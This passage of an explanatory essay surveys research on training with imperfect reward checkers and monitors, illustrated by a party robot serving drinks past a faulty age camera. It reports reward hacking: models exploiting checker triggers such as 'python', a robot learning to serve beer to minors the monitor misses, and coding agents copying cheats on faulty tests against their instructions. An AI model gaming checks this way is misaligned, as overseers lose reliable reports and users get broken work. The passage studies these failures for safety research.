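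Misses did more damage than false alarms, even though both settings had a J of 0.3. The equation suggests a reason. Most answers are wrong early in training, so if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, rewards are rare and each one stands out from its group. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 with false alarms only and 0.7 with misses only, so learning should start more than twice as fast. This is a rough guide, because the equation assumes large groups and these had eight answers. Rad and colleagues point instead to their analysis of the final stage of training, but it predicts the opposite result.

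In a smaller experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), misses also did more harm than false alarms. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4 per cent across six tests after training with a clean checker. The average was 47.8 per cent with 10 per cent false alarms and 46.8 per cent with 10 per cent misses, although J was 0.9 in both cases.

### How the errors are grouped

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that models tolerated a good deal of symmetric noise, in which both error rates are the same. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and measured its average score, out of 100, on 90 others. In their main experiment, the noise either reversed every verdict in a group of answers to a problem or left them all alone, and this was decided at random again each time that problem came up. The score stayed within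 1 point of clean training when the noise affected up to 20 per cent of groups, and fell by about 2 points at 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, the best score in each run was 8 points lower on average.

These figures are less precise than they look. At 20 per cent noise, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

Reversing a whole group is also a mild form of noise. The model learns the right lesson from most groups and the opposite lesson from the rest, so at 20 per cent noise, 60 per cent of the signal remains on average. Flipping the verdicts on single answers, which is closer to a camera misreading one guest at a time, scrambles the comparisons within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the verdicts this way, the final score was about 2 points below the score from clean training, while reversing 10 per cent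 of groups made almost no difference. They ran the single-answer version only twice.

They also tried asymmetric noise, with 25 combinations of miss and false-alarm rates, but they explain that this experiment cannot show which error is worse. Each time a problem came up, one random draw decided whether to fail all the correct answers in the group, and another decided whether to pass all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every answer got the same verdict and the model learned nothing about correctness from the group. If both happened, training favored the wrong answers. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chance of any of these outcomes, so it can't explain a difference in scores.

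### Why some studies find noise harmless and others don't

Studies that redraw the errors on every attempt tend to find that noise does little harm. Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimals, and found that moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Errors that the models could learn to trigger were much more damaging. The effect of noise also depends on the model and the details of training.

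Many training methods use a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its original behaviour. Noise shrinks the reward by the factor J but leaves this penalty at full strength, so the two balance sooner. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that under a fixed KL penalty the model ends up less accurate than it would with clean rewards, however long it trains. It still ends up better than it started. Rad and colleagues also find such a balance point in their theory but set the penalty to zero in their experiments.

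Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending on the model. Restoring clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, recovered about 6 points in a short test, so leaving it out may explain part of the loss.

El Mansouri and colleagues also adapted the idea behind surrogate rewards to GRPO. They corrected for the estimated error rates of existing reward models after comparing the answers in a group, because the comparison would have cancelled out an earlier correction. This improved results by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

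Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, although J is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

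Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on that mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the questions when given only the first 60 per cent of each. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In the survey, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model, and some of those models may appear to tolerate noise because of what they knew before the training.

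The clearest evidence of harm comes from errors that stay the same throughout training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found some correct answers in data that earlier studies had described as entirely wrong. After they removed the correct answers, models trained on the rest did 8 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a task where models turn questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent.

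Better algorithms did not solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi note that one correction failed on these data even when it used the true error rates. Those rates give the share of answers in the key that are wrong, but the model would need information about which ones are wrong.

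## What happens when the agent can find the errors?

The wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied belonged to particular questions, so the model could not make them turn up more often. A robot at a party has more control over how often it encounters errors, because it decides which guests to approach and what to bring them.

Suppose the camera always reads two of the party's 20 minors as adults because they sit under the dim lamp, and reads the other 18 correctly. The miss rate is 10 per cent. Delivering a beer earns the robot 1 point more than delivering juice, but the monitor deducts 10 points if it flags the beer's recipient as a minor. Early in training, the robot tries beer at every table, and the monitor catches nine violations in ten. The robot soon learns to bring juice to the 18 minors, but it keeps serving beer to the two under the lamp because that always earns the extra point.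 By the end, the monitor misses every remaining violation and its violation count has fallen to zero, although the camera is no worse than before.

This can happen without the robot intending to deceive. It cannot detect age, so it cannot represent "a minor who passes as an adult". It estimates the reward for each drink at each table and raises the estimate when the actual reward is higher. A table of real adults would produce the same rewards and the same estimates.

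### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a general model of this problem. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designer wants. A corruption function C converts it into the observed reward, which is the only one the agent receives:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In most states C changes nothing. Serving a beer to a minor under the dim lamp should get a 0, but C changes it to a 1. Because C is fixed, the agent can't average the error out by visiting that state repeatedly.

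The paper measures failure as *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than an agent that knew the world from the start. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high observed reward by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

No agent can solve the problem without some limit on the errors. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

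In the first world, the true reward is Ṙ and the corruption function is C. In the second, the true reward is reversed to 1 − Ṙ, and the corruption function reverses it back before applying C. Both worlds produce the same observations, so the agent behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the second.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could reach in the first world. The agent's regret is M − G there and G − m in the second world. These regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy in the first world, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

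The robot faces a small version of this problem. Its rewards are consistent with either adults or minors sitting under the lamp at the party, and it cannot find out which by practicing more at the same tables.

Everitt and colleagues then consider an easier problem, in which at most q states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. Even so, they construct cases in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1, and two corrupt states are enough to cause it. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. Both agents settle on the state that looks best, which in these cases is corrupt. Because these are worst cases, they show that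 a few errors can ruin a policy, but not that they usually do.

### Feedback from outside the state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, nothing it observes in other states contradicts it. The first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state without visiting it, for instance from a person who evaluates a description of the state. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback.

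An agent can provably learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most q of the observations can be wrong.

The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on what the information is about. The dim lamp fits this assumption because a camera at the front door would read the same guests under better light and expose the mistake. Ben, the 16-year-old whom the camera always takes for an adult, does not fit it. If his face causes the error, readings from every corner of the room will give the same wrong age, and so will the majority vote. The host would need a different kind of evidence, such as a document check at the door, which would serve as the safe state.

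### Choosing at random among good options

The second remedy, *quantilisation*, needs no extra information. The agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. An agent that maximises observed reward would instead choose the state with the highest value, which is likely to contain a large upward error. With a random pick, the chance of choosing a corrupt state is only the proportion of listed states that are corrupt.

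If q of N states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and Everitt and colleagues prove that the average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With 0.1 per cent of states corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. The result depends on the same easy conditions as before, in which good states are plentiful and the agent can stay in any of them. The paper also gives a version for agents that must keep moving, but describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

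The researchers tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and each empty tile had a true reward of 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
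|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser did roughly as well as expected from a fair random choice among the high-reward tiles (0.60 and 0.72). With one goal tile, all three thresholds leave the same two tiles to choose from, so the average should be about 0.45 each time. The quantiliser did much worse at the higher thresholds, and the paper does not explain why.

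Quantilisation protects the average reward, which is not what the host cares about most. A quantilising robot would still settle on serving beer under the lamp in some runs.

### Checkers with deliberate faults

The theory does not quantify the damage a given error does in practice. Egashira and colleagues measured this by building faults into an automatic checker. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answers, so the researchers could track each model's true accuracy alongside the rewards from the faulty checker. Training lasted 500 steps. Each step used new sums, and the model gave four answers to each sum.

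They observed four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the checker makes practically no errors, and the model learns normally.
- **Delay:** the model learns more slowly but ends at a similar level.
- **Plateau:** the model improves and then stops well short of that level.
- **Collapse:** the model gets worse, in some cases until almost every answer is wrong.

The next table shows the percentage of 500 new sums that each model answered correctly on a single attempt.

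| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random misses, 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random misses, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false alarms, 20% | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random false alarms, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
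| Accepts wrong answers that are less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers that are less than 100% off | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false alarms mostly caused delay, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Even when a checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But Egashira and colleagues point out that a model cannot learn a topic if the checker rejects every answer on it. The robot faces a similar limit with Anna. The camera always classifies her as a minor, so nothing the robot does at her table will make wine acceptable to the monitor.

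Systematic misses were much more harmful. The checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. From then on, nearly every answer earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote what looked like a computer program and invented its output, in one example giving −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The checker rewarded the invented outputs every time, and the models could no longer do arithmetic they had been able to do before training.

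An intermittent fault can still cause harm, but how much depends on how often it occurs. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen got worse at first, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below the normal level. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally.

The average rewards suggest why. When the fault fires half the time, a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, so the model earns more from ordinary arithmetic once it gets more than half its sums right. When the fault fires 80 per cent of the time, the model has to get more than 80 per cent right.

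### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

To explain the difference between the trigger words, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. They first score each answer y by how much better it is than the other answers to the same sum, using the true rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. This score is the advantage A*(y). They then average it over S_t, the set of answers that contain the trigger:

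C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over every y in S_t

Suppose one of four answers is correct. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is about 0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is about −0.58. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in correct answers.

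The other factor is how often the model produces the trigger before training. The researchers trained a separate model for each of dozens of three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
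| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany good work spread with it, even if they start out rare, and training plateaus. A rare phrase that accompanies bad work tends to disappear, because correct answers become dominant before the model has produced the phrase often enough for it to spread. If such a phrase is common from the start, the checker rewards it too often for correct answers to become dominant. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

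This is why the error rate before training is a poor guide to the results of training. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the models' scores by only 3 to 6 points, while one that accepted a phrase found in about 13 per cent of answers destroyed the model's ability. In another test, the researchers halved the range of the checker that tolerated near misses, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, probably because it trained the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

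The starting rate also misleads because it depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two models did not affect it.

With a perfect checker every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse took one every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Similarly, a host who checked documents on one evening in ten might improve the robot's service without breaking its habit of bringing beer to the table under the lamp.

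The pattern held across repeated runs, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. All the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with faults the researchers added on purpose.

### Errors that real checkers make

Gupta and Joshi's survey supports the same conclusion for a wider range of checkers. They find that the structure of the errors determines what kind of effect they have on training, while the error rate determines how severe that effect is. Random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Persistent errors that it cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. In one study they describe, 94 per cent of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase because the language model judging them accepted it.

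How soon a model finds a fault seems to depend on what the fault rewards. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judging model a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. They tested four biases on two sets of tasks. The model in training exploited the bias in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each set of tasks, it started sooner when the favoured feature had tended to accompany good answers early in training. This is consistent with the idea of conditional advantage, although there were only six cases.

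Some lasting errors do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two sets of tests for the same 250 programming tasks, one with about three tests per task and the other with about a hundred. The small set accepted many wrong programs, which raised the model's training reward by 8.4 points. But after 400 training steps, the model scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than it did with the large set, and the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones had not grown.

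The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for more. The mistakes were also specific to their tasks, with no common trigger that the model could exploit across tasks. By contrast, a robot can return to a table under a dim lamp every evening, and the same delivery works each time. The study used small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or longer training might change the result.

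The survey draws its conclusions from a narrow range of experiments. Besides the heavy reliance on Qwen models, most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the trained models exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects across studies, not their size. All the studies concern language models, so applying their findings to a robot with a camera is an inference based on the fact that both learn from reward.

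### Checkers that lose accuracy as the model changes

A checker can also get worse without changing, because the answers it judges change. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checking models with 15 answering models and found that the checkers caught far fewer wrong answers when the answering model was stronger. Weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models make subtler ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one checker caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent.

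That comparison used different finished models, whereas *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) followed a checker while a model was trained against it. The checker, a small model, had done well on a fixed set of mathematics answers. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose above those from GPT-4o, which served as the reference, and the trained model's real performance later collapsed. The rewards from a rule-based checker stayed close to the reference throughout.

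Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the errors more closely. Their judges marked answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models check whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

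The rising share does not prove that the weak judge became less accurate overall, because it covers only new credits, and real improvements may have become rarer as training went on. But on a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the later rewards were not producing real progress. Gupta and Joshi still regard it as a hypothesis that, in general, checkers with a reference answer lose accuracy as the trained model changes.

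### Copying another agent's accepted violation

An agent can also learn an error from another agent's work. If several robots shared a log of deliveries the monitor had approved, one beer served under the lamp would appear in the log as an example of good service.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this question, with 20,111 AI agents that write programs. Each agent received a problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check usually labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected", depending on whether it passed the tests.

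When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that programs which passed the visible tests counted as accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only work that followed the rules.

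The record gave agents a working method for cheating as well as apparent permission, so removing the permission reduced copying but did not stop it. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

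Labelling the cheat as accepted also made warnings less effective. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which one planted agent always cheated and each agent saw the programs of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the planted rule-abiding agents stayed silent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

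Whether a violation spreads or dies out depends partly on how hard the task is. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) derives a condition for the case where cheats are still rare. Each agent sees k accepted programs. Let θ be the chance that it submits a cheat when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that it passes when none of them is. The share of cheats grows if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.1. On an easy task where u is 0.8, kθ/u is 0.63, and the share shrinks because agents produce enough correct programs to dilute the cheats. On a hard task where u is 0.3, kθ/u is 1.67 and the share grows.

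The two studies found different models susceptible. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats in up to 85 per cent of cases, but GPT-5.5 almost never did. The model versions, tasks and kinds of cheating differed, so neither result supports a general ranking of developers.

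Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The models' weights were fixed, so the agents copied what they had just read rather than learning a new policy. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, most of the effect on the next problem disappeared. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a shared memory or the data for later training.

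## How does one wrong label affect what comes after it?

A monitor can apply the rule about minors to each delivery separately. If the camera misreads a guest's age once and gets it right the next time, the first mistake need not affect the second verdict. But to apply "exactly one drink per person", the monitor has to keep a record of who already has a drink. A wrong label goes into that record and can affect later verdicts, even if every later label is correct.

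### Reward machines

Researchers often build this kind of memory as a *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that reads event labels and gives rewards based on the sequence so far. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward machine by its states, the facts its labels can include, and two functions that depend only on the current state and the latest label. δᵤ gives the next state, and δᵣ gives the reward.

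A machine for one guest and one drink could look like this, with invented rewards:

| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Guest receives a drink | Served | 1 |
| Served | Guest receives a drink | Failed | −1 |
| Any | No drink | Unchanged | 0 |

The restraining bolt contains the same kind of machine, but it adds rewards to those the agent already receives, whereas a reward machine can supply the whole reward. In both cases the agent receives the machine's state as an extra observation.

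This machine has no route from "served" back to "waiting". That suits the rule, since a guest who has been served stays served, but it also means the machine cannot return to "waiting" after a wrong label moves it to "served".

### One misread face, two wrong records

Suppose Clara and Dora are both adults, and the host has given the monitor a photo of each. The monitor runs one copy of the machine per guest, and the robot brings a drink to anyone whose machine is in the state "waiting". The robot serves Clara first. The camera misreads her face at that moment, but every other reading is correct.

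The misreading can take two forms. In a *false match*, the camera mistakes one person for another, such as Clara for Dora. In a *false non-match*, it fails to recognise Clara, and the monitor opens a second record for her, as if she were a new guest.

| | Correct reading | False match | False non-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's face, as read at the first delivery | Clara | Dora | New guest |
| Record afterwards | Clara served, Dora waiting | Clara waiting, Dora served | Clara and Dora waiting, new guest served |
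| Later deliveries | One to Dora | One to Clara | One to Clara, one to Dora |
| Final record | One drink each | One drink each | One drink each |
| Drinks Clara and Dora really get | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Reward the robot receives | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward from a perfect monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |

After the false match, Dora gets nothing because her record already shows a drink, and Clara gets a second drink because her record shows none. The robot still receives full reward. After the false non-match, it receives an extra point because the machine counts three first drinks. If the robot could cause this error, for instance by approaching guests from behind, the error would be exploitable, and training would reinforce the behavior that causes it.

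A head count would expose the false non-match, because the monitor ends up with three records for two guests, but it would miss the false match. A log of the seats would expose the false match, because both drinks went to the same seat.

Even a low error rate leaves errors in many records if each record covers many deliveries. If the camera misidentified one guest in 50 at the moment of delivery, at random, a monitor that logged 20 deliveries an evening would have at least one error in its record on about one evening in three (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

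### An uncertain record as a decision problem

Li and colleagues ask how an agent should act if it can't be sure what state the machine is in. In their framework, the agent has an *abstraction model* instead of access to the correct labels. An abstraction model is any fallible source, such as a classifier or a sensor, that turns the agent's observations so far into an estimate.

They prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part includes the machine's true state, so the best policy has to consider everything the agent has observed, not just its latest guess about its progress.

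Replacing one abstraction model with another does not change the best possible policy, because the model only processes observations the agent already has. A good model does make that policy much easier to learn. Access to the correct labels can change the best policy, but only if the agent's own view of the world is incomplete. The party robot's view is incomplete because it cannot see who anyone is. Its camera is part of the monitor and supplies information the robot lacks, so a better camera could also improve the best policy.

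Li and colleagues calculate the training reward from correct labels, and only the agent's own reading of its progress is noisy. At the party, the faulty monitor's wrong labels also set the reward. After the false match in the table, a robot rewarded according to correct labels would lose a point for Clara's second drink and could learn to rely less on the record. With the faulty monitor, the robot gains a point for the same delivery.

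Errors build up in the record the same way at the party, because the buildup depends on the labels and the machine, not on the reward. The agents' success in learning to work around the errors does not transfer to the party, but a designer could recreate the conditions for it in a simulator by calculating the reward from the guests' true identities while showing the robot only what a fallible camera would report.

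### Three ways to track the machine's state

Li and colleagues compare three methods and illustrate them with a robot that has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The robot can locate itself but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. Four cells of its small grid hold gold and two hold pyrite. The robot has a fixed estimate of the probability that each of these six cells holds gold.

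The *naive* method treats the most likely label as correct and updates the machine's state to match. One of the pyrite cells has an estimated 0.6 probability of being gold, so a robot that digs there records as certain that it has gold, and every later state builds on that mistake.

*Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each state of the machine. At each step, the new belief in state u is

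Σ (old belief in u′) × (probability of label σ), summed over every u′ and σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u

This formula can still be overconfident, as the naive method is, because it treats every label as independent evidence. Suppose the robot digs in a cell with an estimated 0.30 probability of gold. Its belief that it has gold becomes 0.30. A second dig there raises the belief to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51, and a third raises it to about 0.66. After k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is about 0.97 for ten digs. The belief should stay at 0.30, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

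*Temporal dependency modelling* estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history. The estimator can be a neural network with a memory, trained on past episodes with known true states so it can learn which readings merely repeat earlier ones. For the gold problem, Li and colleagues used a simpler version that updates the belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated photographs of one face. Suppose the host's rule is that once a minor has joined a table, the table gets only soft drinks for the rest of the evening. A 30-year-old woman sits down, and the camera system estimates a 0.30 probability that she is a minor. If the system treats each photograph as independent, three identical photographs raise the belief that a minor has joined the table to 0.66, and ten raise it to 0.97, although the repeated photographs contain no new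 information about her.

If she then shows her passport, independent updating sets the probability that the latest label is "minor" to zero. But the machine has no transition out of the state "a minor has joined", so the belief does not change. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, when the agent sees only part of the world, independent updating can give the wrong belief no matter how good its classifier is. The naive method has the same defect, but temporal dependency modelling avoids it because it can revise its estimate of what the earlier photographs showed.

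Repetition also misleads a monitor that simply counts flags. The invented party monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of adults and misses 20 per cent of minors, and two in three of the guests it flags are minors. If its errors were random each time, 99 per cent of the guests it flagged three times running would be minors. If its errors depended entirely on the guest's face, the share would still be two in three after three flags. The daily self-portraits that NIST ran through its age software fall between these two cases, because the estimates varied from day to day around a persistent error.

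### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues tested the methods on gold mining and three larger tasks. In the first of the larger tasks, an agent drives along a road to fetch a package and bring it home. It passes a traffic light on the way, and the penalty for running a red light arrives only when it gets home. The agent's camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection.

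In the second task, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and earns a reward for leaving once three kitchen chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot cannot see which chores are done until it enters the kitchen. Opening the door carries a small penalty, as does doing each chore. In the third task, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour and then drive to a portal.

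For these three tasks, the researchers trained the classifiers on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes of random behaviour. They compared the methods with an agent that always had the correct labels, and with a "memory-only" agent that remembered its past observations but had no reward machine.

The agents with temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as the agent with correct labels and finished about as well. The memory-only agent made little progress on any task. The results of the other two methods depended on the task:

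| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in a pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs in the same cells repeatedly | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders about outside | Goes in and does the chores |

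When the naive agent reverses through the intersection, the light is less likely to be red than not, so the agent records that it has committed no violation. This record is usually right, but it rules out the possibility that the agent ran a red light. With independent updating, the agent keeps that possibility open and learns to face the light and wait.

The independent method is the one that fails in the kitchen. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, calculates the error. After t steps outside, the agent's belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, whereas the true probability is one in three. After ten steps, the agent would be about 95 per cent sure that all three chores were done, whereas the true probability is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent.

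The naive agent succeeds in the kitchen partly by luck. The chance that a chore is already done is one in three, which is less than half, so the agent assumes that no chore is done and goes in, where it can check. If the chance had been two in three, it would have concluded by the same reasoning that there was nothing to do.

Modelling the correlation between errors helped because it changed which actions seemed useful. An agent that treats errors as independent can most easily become more certain by repeating the same reading. Once repetition no longer raises its belief, the agent has to look for new information in another cell or inside the kitchen. At a party, the equivalent would be checking a document instead of taking a fourth photograph under the same lamp.

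In the colour task, all three methods led to good policies, even though the naive and independent methods tracked the machine's state poorly when the car moved at random. Li and colleagues think the agents learned to avoid situations where the classifiers were unsure. The classifiers were least certain when the car was almost close enough to count as touching a pillar, and a trained car could drive closer. An agent has a reason to do this when the training reward is based on what the car actually did. If the reward came from the same classifier, an uncertain reading that earned reward would be as good for the agent as a clear one.

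The best method also requires the most from its designer, because it needs examples of the machine's true states for the particular task. Li and colleagues warn that the method could do badly where important transitions are too rare to appear in the training data. For the party, somebody would have to record what each guest actually received over very many rounds.

### When noisy labels also set the reward

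Later work doesn't assume that the agent receives the true reward, so it is closer to the case of a faulty monitor. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a fixed set of labelled examples, then used its labels to determine both the machine's state and the reward. As they point out, the agent then solves a substitute for the real task. The two tasks are the same only if the classifier makes no mistakes.

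*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes on task success. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, labelled pictures of a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. The labels set the training reward, and the researchers then checked how often the robot actually completed each task. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

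| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Belief with known constraints | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53 | 44 | 73 | 72 |
| Close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 16 | 13 | 53 | 97 |

Adding knowledge about the labels and the world gave better results. Replacing firm verdicts with probabilities did not help by itself, since independent updating never beat the naive method here. The method with known constraints uses each label's measured error rates and facts about the world, such as that a locked drawer can't open. If the model reports an open drawer while the drawer is still locked, the machine gives the report little weight. A party monitor could similarly use the fact that a guest can't have received a drink from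 the robot if the robot has not yet been to their seat.

Constraints can't fully make up for a label that carries almost no information. Closing and locking was the only task that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window. The model correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59 per cent of frames, and its precision and recall imply a detection margin of about 0.1.

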